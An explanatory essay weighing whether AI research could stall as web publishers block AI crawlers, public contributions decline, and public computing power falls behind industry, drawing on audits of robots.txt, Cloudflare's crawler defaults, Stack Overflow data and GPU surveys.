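# Could AI research stall if open data and public computing power collapse?

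## The scenario and the argument behind it

Large AI models learn from published text, code, images and other material, much of it on the open web. Researchers outside the large AI companies depend on the same material, and on processors that universities, governments or donors provide. But many publishers now block the crawlers that collect web pages for AI training, or ask for payment, and the processors that the largest models need have become concentrated in a small number of companies.

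In the stall scenario, these trends continue until open data and public computing power collapse, nobody finds a way to train models with less data, and new models stop becoming more capable. Models were still improving in September 2026, when Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in the field, reported in a data insight that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, was rising by about 14 points a year.

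### Basic terms

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a very large body of text, predicts each token from the ones before it, and adjusts itself after every error. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. They expected the largest training runs to reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition.

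A learning method is data-hungry if it needs far more examples than a person does to reach the same skill. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives an example from AI research. Today's models learned to understand the Transformer, the network design most of them use, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use the idea in different settings, because the paper that introduced it was not enough. Data efficiency, which Forethought and many researchers call "sample efficiency", is how much a method learns from a given amount of data. A method that reaches the same result with half the data is twice as data-efficient.

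A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody owns. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, applies the word to the scientific literature and compares it with the common farmland of preindustrial England. He argues that this farmland disappeared through enclosure, the conversion of shared land into private property between about 1600 and 1800, and not through overuse. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, use "data commons" for the web as the shared source of training data. The term is most useful when it also includes the people and institutions that keep producing and maintaining the material, because a commons can fail when they leave as well as when access is restricted.

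### The argument in four premises

Written out as an argument, the scenario has four premises.

1. Open data and public computing power are shrinking.
2. Models built by present methods stop improving when new data stops.
3. Without those shared resources, nobody will find methods that need less data.
4. The resulting stall would last.

The conclusion is that the capabilities of later models are frozen. The first three premises imply only a stall, meaning a period when capabilities barely rise. A freeze is a stall that does not end by itself, so the conclusion also depends on the claim about duration.

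No published work appears to make this whole argument. Its four premises come from claims that different people made for different purposes, and several of those people expect progress to continue.

The closest single statement came from Pablo Villalobos, the Epoch AI researcher who led the study of the text supply. In an interview for Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet’s written knowledge by 2026*, he said that if chatbots used up all the available data, and data efficiency did not advance further, he would expect "a relative stagnation in the field". Models would then improve only slowly, as researchers found new algorithmic ideas and people went on producing new data. That would be a stall at most. His statement matches premise 2, with the added condition that methods do not improve. It does not involve public computing power or enclosure, because the companies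 in his example run short only after training their models on all the available data.

Villalobos also thought the outcome unlikely. In the same interview, he said that if companies managed to train on private data, such as the conversations that Meta planned to use, and it proved as useful as public web text, the leading ones would quite likely have enough data until the end of the decade. In their paper, however, Villalobos and colleagues doubted that companies would use private messages at scale, because of legal obstacles and because competing platforms hold them. His optimism in the interview therefore rested partly on a source that his own paper had set aside. The team still reached a similar forecast in the paper, because they expected developers to spend much more on ways around the shortage as data grew scarce, and expected those efforts to succeed.

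Of the four premises, the shrinking of open data has the most direct support. Longpre and colleagues examined the rules that website owners set for crawlers and found that restrictions rose steeply within a single year. They warned that the closing of the web would also harm academic and non-commercial research. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) describe an already measurable decline in the openness and availability of online information. They write for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, two organisations that campaign for an open internet. They blame both technology firms that sign exclusive agreements or ignore owners' wishes and owners who respond with blocking, licences and lawsuits.

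For computing power, the published claim is instead about a gap between institutions. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide", in which institutions without specialised hardware have in effect lost their place at the frontier, the level of the most capable models. A university whose computing capacity doubles while a company's grows tenfold has fallen behind without losing anything, so anyone who defends premise 1 has to decide whether "shrinking" means an absolute loss or a shrinking share. The share may be what matters for research on the largest models. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects computing power to data by pointing out that a well-run data cooperative or an open collaboration can still depend on processors that only a few organisations control, which makes computing power the easiest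 point at which to block an AI commons.

Villalobos and colleagues supply most of the support for premise 2, and they state it with care. If developers had trained on all public text, they could still enlarge the model while the data stayed the same. In the study's simple calculation this brings gains worth up to a further hundredfold increase in well-balanced training, and then the curve flattens. The team did not expect a complete halt when the text ran out, but they thought that progress beyond 2030 would need new ideas. Forethought, which argues against a lasting data limit, grants that limited data already takes something away from the gains of larger pre-training. It adds that the overall pace held up in 2025 because new techniques, reinforcement learning among them, made up the difference. (In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks and a score on each attempt steers its training.)

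The argument has a gap between its two premises. Premise 1 is about data that anyone may use, while premise 2 is about data that reaches the companies at the frontier. Those companies can still license text from a news archive behind a paywall. *Data Disappears*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, considers what would happen if free training data became off-limits. Its answers include OpenAI's agreements with the image library Shutterstock and The Associated Press. A later article from the same publisher, *Web Data Diminishes*, describes a more specific fear that soon only wealthy developers would be able to afford timely, high-quality web data. That would be bad for everyone else but would leave the frontier supplied. The argument works only if closure also reduces what rich companies can get, either because owners refuse to sell at any price or because people stop producing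 the material.

Premise 3 has the least support. The closest published claim is in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025), which raises the concern that closure will concentrate the ability to innovate in a few big actors. Those actors could still innovate, so to conclude that innovation would stop, one must also assume that the companies would not look for data-efficient methods or would fail to find them, and that outsiders would have found them.

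Premise 3 has some support. Forethought notes that some improvements to algorithms show their benefits only when developers train with more computing power and more data, so a group with small machines could have a good idea and never find out that it was good. But that argument is mainly about computing power. Losing open data does less damage to the search for methods because, as Forethought also points out, researchers can use the same data in every experiment, and old collections do not wear out. Scarcity also gives companies a reason to search. Premise 3 would be much easier to defend if it were only that the public would not find such methods.

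The claim that a stall would last draws on the idea of lock-in, in which a technology keeps its lead because of what people have already invested in it. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will make lock-in worse in science, by making existing approaches so productive that they become harder to leave. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) takes plateaus seriously but thinks one would probably be temporary, whether its cause was technical or economic, because cheaper computing and better algorithms would eventually make investment attractive again.

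The conclusion needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each make it much less likely. If, for illustration, each premise has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. That figure covers only this route to a freeze, and capabilities could stop rising for other reasons.

### Three things that could freeze

"AI research could stall" can mean that progress stops in at least three things. One is public science, the work that researchers publish and that others can check, repeat and build on. Another is learning methods, the procedures for making a model from data, no matter who knows them. A third is what the best models can do. Learning methods are easy to confuse with the models they produce. In Forethought's example, a network trained to play chess plays Go badly, while AlphaZero, a learning algorithm, can master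 either game when trained on it.

Public AI research can stop while methods and capabilities keep advancing. Suppose publishers block the crawler of a university group that studies language models. The blocking tools are crude and, as *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* warns, block researchers and archives along with companies. The group then loses its time on a government computer. It can no longer train a model of useful size or test what others claim about theirs, so it gives up the subject. In the same year, a company licenses the archives the group could not read, tests a more data-efficient algorithm on its own processors, keeps the algorithm secret and sells a better model. Someone who counted only published papers would conclude that research had stalled.

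Free access to finished models would not fix this. Some companies release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, without the training data. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* reports the criticism that such a release gives people the model but not the means to produce or contest it.

Capabilities can also keep rising for a time after learning methods stop improving. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, breaks the growth of AI's effective computing power into three factors. Each year, computing per dollar is multiplied by about 1.5, spending by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Together these multiply effective computing power by roughly 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. If algorithms stopped improving and the other two trends held, it would be multiplied by 3.75 a year (1.5 × 2.5). That would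 be a severe slowdown but still a great deal of growth. Whether it produced more capable models would then depend on whether the data shortage in premise 2 occurred.

### Pauses, AI winters and diminishing returns

Progress can slow for reasons unrelated to the data commons. A deliberate pause is the easiest of these to distinguish from a stall, because someone chooses it and can reverse it. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the summer of 2026 and restarted it on 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra*. In September it paused training of its latest models again, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Neither pause was due to a shortage, whereas in the stall described here, developers would be trying to improve their models and failing.

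Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* describes an AI winter as part of a cycle in which hype attracts investment, which brings advances and more hype. Businesses then discover the limits of the current technology, funders withdraw and many developers close. Leicht saw the conditions for such a downturn in 2024, when the most advanced AI made no substantial profit and required ever more capital. A winter may leave researchers with plenty of data and ideas but no funding, whereas in the stall scenario there could be willing investors but no useful data left to buy. A long stall would probably drive investors away too, and it might then be hard for outsiders to tell whether the stall or the winter had come first.

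Ordinary diminishing returns are harder to separate from the scenario, because data scarcity is often one of their causes. With diminishing returns, each gain takes more resources than the last, but gains keep coming. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) lists the finite supply of human-made data, the cost of computing and the growing use of AI-generated text in training as sources of friction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a scenario called "Progress slows", in which the AI systems of 2030 are useful assistants that still lack robust abilities to learn new skills. In that scenario, there are shortages of data, hardware, energy and natural resources, and progress continues at a lower rate.

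An experiment could in principle distinguish ordinary diminishing returns from premise 2. A developer would use present methods with ten times the computing power and no new data. Under ordinary diminishing returns, the model would still improve by a worthwhile amount. Under premise 2, each further tenfold increase would improve it less, until the gain was close to nothing, and adding a large body of fresh text would restore progress.

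## Open training data: how it is lost and how much has been lost

Premise 1 combines a claim about data with a claim about computing power. Before checking the data claim, it helps to define what losing open data would mean, because text isn't used up the way grass or fish are.

### A commons that copying does not use up

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain and bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that this happens when nobody governs the pasture. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, she documented irrigation systems, fisheries and mountain pastures that their users had kept going for centuries.

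Ostrom found that shared resources that last tend to have eight features. It is clear who may use the resource and what belongs to it. The rules suit local conditions, and those who take from the resource also contribute to it. Users have a say in the rules, monitor one another, punish violations according to their seriousness, and can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Governments accept the users' right to organise, and large systems have several layers of organisation.

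Any number of people can copy a text without using it up, but maintaining it takes money and time. Somebody has to pay for servers, check entries, document datasets and defend licences, and money or time spent on one of these tasks is not available for another. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* reports that in 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, attributed 65% of its most expensive traffic to crawlers and said that the bandwidth used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. The crawlers were straining shared server capacity, although the articles remained intact.

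By Ostrom's standards, the open web looks more like Hardin's unregulated pasture than a governed commons. Anyone may crawl it without giving anything back, and those who ignore a site owner's wishes often face no penalty. Wikipedia has detailed rules for its editors but little control over the companies that copy it. Since copying does not harm the text, the main dangers are that owners will close what was open (enclosure) and that people will stop producing new material or maintaining what exists (under-supply).

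Writers on AI use "enclosure" for two different processes. In what Macpherson and Tumadóttir call "extractive enclosure", dominant technology firms treat human knowledge as free raw material. In "defensive enclosure", owners impose restrictions to protect themselves. Williams is concerned mainly with the first. He grants that AI companies leave the existing commons in place, but argues that they turn shared wealth into private gain on an unprecedented scale. Even if this is as unjust as he believes, it does not by itself make any text harder to get. The argument that AI research could stall therefore depends on defensive enclosure, or on Williams's further claim that AI damages the communities that keep the commons supplied.

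Open data can therefore shrink because owners block access to it, because people stop contributing, or because machine-written text dilutes what they contribute.

### Blocked access

Website owners use a small text file called robots.txt to list which crawlers should avoid which pages. The convention dates from the 1990s. It is not legally enforceable, though all the major search engines respect it.

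Longpre and colleagues used robots.txt files for the audit that remains the baseline on this subject. They examined about 14,000 of the sites behind three large public collections of web text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Roughly 4,000 were the largest sources by number of tokens, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of sites that appear in all three collections. For each site, they looked up monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024 in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if the site completely blocked at least one crawler from a group of AI developers and web archives.

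The share of all tokens in the three collections that came from such sites rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33%, depending on the collection, and among news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. The increase came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for their AI crawlers, which let site owners refuse those crawlers specifically. Part of the increase may therefore reflect objections that owners already had but could not express before. This possibility is a reason for caution about the team's forecast that another 2 to 4% of all tokens, and 7 to 11% of those from the largest sites, would become restricted by April 2025.

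The "at least one crawler" rule also matters. The table shows how the largest sites in C4 restricted each organisation's crawlers in April 2024.

| Crawler | Share of tokens on sites that shut it out completely |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google Search | 1.0% |

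The combined figure for these sites was just over 28%, nearly all of it from sites that refused OpenAI. A university group that depends on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, had lost about half as much, but still more than Google, Cohere or Meta. The audit counted only sites that closed completely, not those with partial restrictions.

Terms of service are stricter, limiting the use of data in some way for 45 to 55% of the tokens in the three collections. They often contradict the same site's robots.txt. Most crawlers ignore them, although the terms may give an owner grounds for a lawsuit.

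Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and filters traffic between websites and their visitors, counted more than 3.8 million domains that used its service to tell crawlers not to train on their content. In September 2026 it reported that 17% of website owners restricted AI training, while fewer than 1% blocked search crawlers. These figures cannot extend the 2024 series because they measure sites instead of tokens, so a large newspaper counts the same as an abandoned blog. They also need some care because Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers. The 2026 announcement calls crawlers that serve both search and training the largest category, at 36.6% of verified crawler traffic, but a Cloudflare chart in *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 36.6% for mixed use and 51.8% for training alone.

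### Cloudflare's new defaults

Cloudflare matters more to this question than most companies because it can block crawlers as well as tell them what a site's owner wants. According to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, the company's July 2026 announcement, more than 20% of web domains sit behind its network. The announcement set out new defaults for domains that joined Cloudflare from 15 September. On pages with advertisements, Cloudflare would block both training crawlers and agents, which are automated programs that act for a person in real time. Search crawlers could still enter. A crawler used for both search and training would face the stricter rule, so any site that blocked training would also have blocked the main crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft.

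The version that went live was milder. Cloudflare now recommends settings to new sites based on how they earn money. For new sites with advertising, the settings admit search crawlers, disallow AI training, and block agents on pages with ads. For all other new sites, the settings allow everything, including training. Cloudflare also introduced a "Disallow AI Training" setting, which lets the mixed crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft keep their access for search. In return, the three companies must offer separate opt-outs from training and AI summaries, show site owners how they use each page, and confirm that opting out of training does not lower a site's search ranking. They had to meet these conditions or commit to a date for meeting them. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the arrangement as a shared model with the three companies.

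Accounts differ on which existing sites the change covers. Gulf News' *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* reported that the defaults would also apply to existing free-plan customers who had not chosen a setting. Cloudflare's July post, its September announcement and its help page *Block AI Bots* all describe defaults for new domains. The Gulf News article also still gave the July rule on mixed crawlers, so its claim about existing customers is doubtful. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* reported that sites already blocking training would move to the new setting, and that most customers did not need to change anything.

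The change should therefore increase blocking gradually, as new sites with advertising join. By early October 2026 it had been live for three weeks, too short a time to judge its effect on what crawlers collect. However, it already treats crawlers unequally. According to Search Engine Journal, the setting uses a rule in robots.txt to tell Google what the owner wants, and Microsoft's Bing had not yet added support for such a rule. Google and Microsoft can therefore still collect the pages, and the owner relies on them not to train on what they collect. Cloudflare blocks other training crawlers, which would include a university crawler that gathers text for training.

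### Fewer contributions

Blocking affects material that exists. Under-supply is about material that nobody writes, or that people write somewhere out of public reach.

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially or readily available. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* reports their finding that six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites.

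The comparison rules out some other explanations. If programmers everywhere were asking less because old answers already covered most problems, the Russian and Chinese sites should have declined too. The comparison is less effective at ruling out causes specific to one site or country, such as a change in how Stack Overflow's moderators treated new questions or an upheaval in the Russian technology industry. If some Russian and Chinese programmers managed to use ChatGPT, the true effect was larger than 25%.

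The later decline is much steeper but harder to interpret. In *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, Vincent and Pham cite a fall of about 78% in new questions in the year to late 2025, a raw count with no comparison group. Chatbots and coding assistants are the obvious cause, but a forum's decline can also reinforce itself, since fewer people visit to answer questions once fewer people ask them. Useful knowledge may have fallen by less than 78%, because a few people contribute most of the material in projects of this kind, and many of the missing questions may have been ones that a chatbot could answer from the archive. Vincent argues, however, that nobody can predict which contributions will prove valuable, so many participants are needed to produce the rare excellent ones.

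Vincent and Pham note that Wikimedia reported 8% fewer human page views on Wikipedia after improving its methods for recognising bots. The new methods could themselves have changed the count if they were not also applied to the earlier figures, and readers may have left for other reasons, such as video and social media. More importantly, the published decline is in reading, and the number of editors may not have fallen yet.

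The "paradox of reuse" is that a service that reuses Wikipedia can weaken the source it depends on. Researchers developed the idea around 2015, when Google began to show answers from Wikipedia on its results page without crediting it. Readers who got their answer there had less reason to visit Wikipedia, which draws its new editors and many of its donors from its visitors. For search, restoring the credit and the link was a fairly simple fix. The first chatbots had no links, and later ones brought some back when they added web search. But links help with only part of the problem, because a good chatbot competes with Wikipedia for people's time even if it credits its sources.

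Models are still improving despite the decline of forums, although the paradox alone implies that the decline should have harmed them by now. Vincent and Pham explain this by separating how much effort people put into knowledge work from where the results end up. A programmer who would once have posted a bug and its solution on Stack Overflow may now fix the bug with a coding assistant. The work still produces a record, often richer than a forum post because it includes the commands the assistant ran and their results. Most visitors to Stack Overflow only read, while nearly every user of a coding assistant generates this kind of data. The record goes to the servers of the company that provides the assistant, unless the user has opted out of sharing it.

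Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure". The public still benefits, because companies train models on the records and sell access below cost, but a company could raise its prices or withdraw the service at any time. They offer a conceptual model and do not measure how much effort has moved or how useful the private records are. They also concede that some damage may not have appeared yet. If they are right, the decline of Stack Overflow is a loss to the commons but possibly a gain for the companies, so it cannot be counted as a loss to both when arguing that research could stall.

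Governments and research institutions also publish much open data, and the pressure on it is partly financial. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) reports the views of nineteen senior practitioners from bodies such as the World Bank, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. The practitioners described rising hosting and security costs, shrinking support from funders, and a risk that contributors who feel exploited will close their data. These are the opinions of a small, selected group that the organisers do not claim is representative, but they fit Wikimedia's experience with crawlers.

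### Machine-written text

Dilution can lower the value of open text even as its quantity rises. It also wastes the time of the volunteers who decide what enters the commons. Williams compares the flood of machine-written submissions to an attack that overwhelms a server with requests. Open-source maintainers have to sort through automated code changes and security reports. Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all contributions written with the help of language models. The preprint server arXiv tightened its rules for review articles in computer science in 2025 and limited submission rates in 2026. Williams also cites Spick and colleagues (2026), who counted more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles from 2025 alone.

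This evidence comes from places where someone has to reject bad material and so notices it. The machine-written share of the whole web is harder to establish, because a detector can judge only the finished text and many pages mix a person's work with a model's. Not all machine-written material is bad, either. Williams acknowledges that AI has produced important mathematical results, and a careful machine translation can make an article available in a language that lacked it. The known cases show a growing burden on reviewers, but they do not show how much of the supply of new text to discount.

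Dilution forces developers to spend more on filtering training data, and the generated text they miss can contribute to model collapse, the loss of quality that may follow when models learn from other models' output. Small communities are the most exposed. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* singles out editors of encyclopedias in minority languages, who have few people to check facts and would need a lot of time to identify convincing but false entries.

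### Who can replace what has closed

A company can license data, as OpenAI did from Shutterstock and The Associated Press, and it can also use its own customers' records, as the makers of coding assistants do. A university project or an open archive can usually do neither.

Lawsuits have also put a price on data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors. Williams thinks this settlement makes up most of the money currently expected to reach the people whose work trained the models, a total he puts in the low billions of dollars. He considers that a pittance compared with the revenues the companies hope for. A public research group could not pay a settlement this large, and a settlement between a company and a group of authors does not open any archive to others.

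The exclusive agreements that Macpherson and Tumadóttir criticise go further and shut others out. This can happen even with works that are not under copyright. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* cites research on digitised public domain literature, much of which is held by companies that claim the exclusive right to use it for AI training. Anyone else could legally copy the original books, but would have to scan them again.

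However, companies can replace only so much. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), whom Williams cites, estimated the cost of paying people to write a major model's training text. On their assumptions, which Williams calls generous to the companies, this would be the largest cost of making the model. Companies can afford today's licences partly because they pay for a small fraction of the text and take the rest free. If most owners could enforce a refusal and charged full price, closure would begin to hurt the leading AI companies too. The settlements and contracts so far are nowhere near that point.

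### What is still open

A change to robots.txt applies only to future visits, so existing copies remain. Common Crawl has collected hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. Longpre and colleagues count at least a hundred thousand downloads each for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, so many research groups still have the tokens that the audit classes as restricted. Owners may have legal objections to their use, but researchers can still compare two training methods by running both on C4. Old collections also have an advantage over new ones, since C4, for example, comes from a crawl of April 2019, before chatbots were writing for the web.

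Existing open datasets also go out of date. C4 was built from an April 2019 web crawl, so it contains nothing about later events, programs or scientific results. If news sites and forums stay closed to crawlers, new open crawls will contain relatively more text from shops and company websites, as Longpre and colleagues warned.

A second reason to doubt the scale of the loss is that many crawlers ignore robots.txt. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report by the company TollBit for the second half of 2025, which found that 30% of all web scrapes violated explicit instructions in the file. This does little to help public research, because a university that follows the rules loses access while a less scrupulous company keeps it. Weak enforcement therefore makes the restrictions more unequal as well as less effective. Network-level blocking like Cloudflare's may reduce the company's advantage,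 but it also stops the university.

Openly licensed collections are more durable, because they contain only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have released for reuse. A publisher cannot close them to public researchers by editing a file. But they are small. Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the roughly 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for all usable public text, and the Common Pile has about 8 terabytes of text. Their growth also depends on people continuing to publish under open licences, which the paradox of reuse calls into question.

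### Rival remedies

Paid access is meant to supply a missing market. Websites with advertising admitted search crawlers for decades because, as Cloudflare explains, search sent them visitors and therefore income. Crawlers that collect training data bring no such return, so Cloudflare offers a marketplace where sites can charge for each crawl. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, said in a Cloudflare press release that ending free collection would make room for innovation based on permission and partnership. The strongest argument for this approach is that it pays the people who produce new material. It can also start without new legislation.

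Keller (2026), in *Abundance vs. Scarcity*, objects that such a market creates unnecessary scarcity. Publishers large enough to bargain would get paid, while smaller ones, cultural institutions and researchers would be worse off. He prefers a levy or tax on commercial AI services, with the proceeds going to the institutions that sustain public information and to publicly governed AI systems. This is the more attractive design for the data commons, since it funds upkeep while keeping the texts open, including to universities. Keller advocates it through the think tank Open Future, and he admits that it looks like a distant possibility. It would also have to settle who should receive the money for works that thousands of volunteers made and nobody owns, a question that *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* leaves open.

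In practice the two camps overlap. Keller's own organisation has proposed charging AI companies for bulk access to cultural heritage collections, even where the works are in the public domain, and Creative Commons has cautiously engaged with a publisher-led payment standard. Keller regards these steps as reluctant responses to rising costs. If researchers keep free access, the arrangements could resemble one of Ostrom's durable commons, in which those who take the most also contribute to the upkeep.

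Preference signals are a more modest approach that lets sites state which AI uses they accept. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a common way to do this. Lee and Becker describe a related extension to robots.txt that would let an owner choose whether a visitor may store nothing, quote and link, or reproduce a page in full. Such signals would help public research because an owner who objects only to commercial training could say so and still admit archives and scientists, whom today's crude rules often exclude by accident. Compliance would still be voluntary, but Cloudflare plans to withdraw a crawler's "verified" status if it abuses these signals. This would give the system something like Ostrom's penalties, though one private company would decide when to apply them.

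None of these remedies would by itself bring programmers back to a public forum. Vincent and Pham suggest rules that would let people export the records of their work with AI systems, or require companies to open those records, so that more of this material becomes publicly available. Such rules would address the movement of new knowledge into private hands more directly than payment for old web pages does, but the records contain much that users or their employers would want to keep private.

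### How far the data half of premise 1 holds

The stock of open text has not collapsed. Old crawls remain available, openly licensed collections add to them, and even in the 2024 audit the restrictions covered only 5 to 7% of all tokens. A change in robots.txt does not make text that has already been collected unusable, although legal claims could still do so for parts of the stock.

The evidence of loss is stronger for new data. In the year to April 2024, many news sites and other major sources began blocking AI crawlers. Stack Overflow has lost much of its activity, partly because of ChatGPT, and reviewers now spend more time on machine-written submissions. Public research groups very probably find it harder to obtain recent, high-quality text than they did in 2022. How much harder is uncertain because the later figures on blocking use a different measure and the Wikipedia figures cover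 readers.

It is therefore fair to say that the supply of new data anyone may use is shrinking, but not that it is collapsing. The supply available to frontier AI companies has not been shown to be shrinking, since they can buy some of the material that has closed and now collect records that never existed on the open web.

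## Computing power for public research

The other half of premise 1 is about processors that researchers outside the large AI companies can use. Any number of groups can train on the C4 text collection at once, but while one group is using a processor, nobody else can. It is also easier to keep people off a machine than off a web page, since the owner only has to refuse them an account.

Shared computing power therefore exists only while someone pays for it. A government, university or donor buys machines, or time on other people's machines, and shares out the hours under rules. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that even free models depend on such payments. Anyone with a laptop can run and improve an ordinary open-source program, whereas a large model needs costly processors to train and to run. They compare such a model to a free library whose catalogue has grown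 so large that readers cannot find a book without hiring a guide.

An absolute loss of public computing power and a shrinking share of the total need separate evidence.

### What governments pay for

In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers researchers processors, data and software from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) count about 900 research teams and educators in the pilot's first two and a half years.

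In August 2026 NSF announced a further $100 million for regional hubs, which will be partnerships of governments, universities, companies and philanthropists. In September it awarded $35 million for an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to turn the pilot into a lasting service. But NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, and NSF's award for ACCESS, which allocates time on research computing systems across the country, ends in 2027.

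The United Kingdom put £250 million into the first stage of its AI Research Resource, made up of the supercomputers Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports the results of an evaluation that the consultancy London Economics carried out for the government. Researchers at 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects. Capacity had been sufficient, but demand was starting to approach its limit as the government extended access to more start-ups. The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the resource twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. Technopolis, another consultancy, forecast that demand for AI computing would grow about thirtyfold by 2031, so even the full expansion might not keep up.

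Salmon also notes that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A machine can fall in the ranking without getting slower if others overtake it.

Each researcher can get less computing power even when the public total grows. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026), which NSF commissioned, warns that the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. AI companies may be contributing to the higher costs, because they buy the same processors. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief said that cloud providers were "sold out". Epoch AI thinks the leading AI companies may take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, which would leave public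 buyers competing for the rest.

Researchers at the most research-intensive US universities also get most of the shared computing time. According to Allen and Taufer, they made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared systems between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the hours.

### What one researcher can use

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The typical respondent could use four GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, for days at a time. The best-supplied respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% could not spread one job over several machines. The sample is small, and it may not be typical because the team recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts.

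A larger and more recent survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, had similar results. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight in every year. These figures may understate what researchers used, since nearly half of the authors whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more GPUs than they disclosed. The figures may also understate what researchers wanted, since those who could not get enough GPUs for a project probably wrote a different paper.

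A few GPUs seem to be enough for most academic work. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, estimates that few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, while many need regular access to four to eight. In an earlier survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more researchers named talent than computing power as important to a project's success. Academics and people in industry reported similar hardware use, but academics more often said their needs were growing faster than their access.

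The shortage is worst for pre-training, which researchers would also have to do to show that a more data-efficient way of building models works. In the papers that Hao and colleagues collected, only 13% of the work was on pre-training, and it used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, with better settings, four A100s, a common type of GPU in universities, could train it in 18 days. The version with 6.9 billion weights would take the same four GPUs about 170 days, which is longer than almost any academic could keep them.

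When outsiders cannot repeat a pre-training run, mistakes about why a method works can last for years. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its training objective, and it took about three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

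### The gap in numbers

Harvard University's Kempner Institute runs one of the largest academic AI clusters. Its awards for 2026, which Harvard University's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals* describes, give Harvard faculty up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days. Suppose that these are H100s, a generation newer than the A100, and that each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs keep a processor only partly busy, so suppose also that it achieves 40% of that speed. A full award then provides

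64 × 30 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

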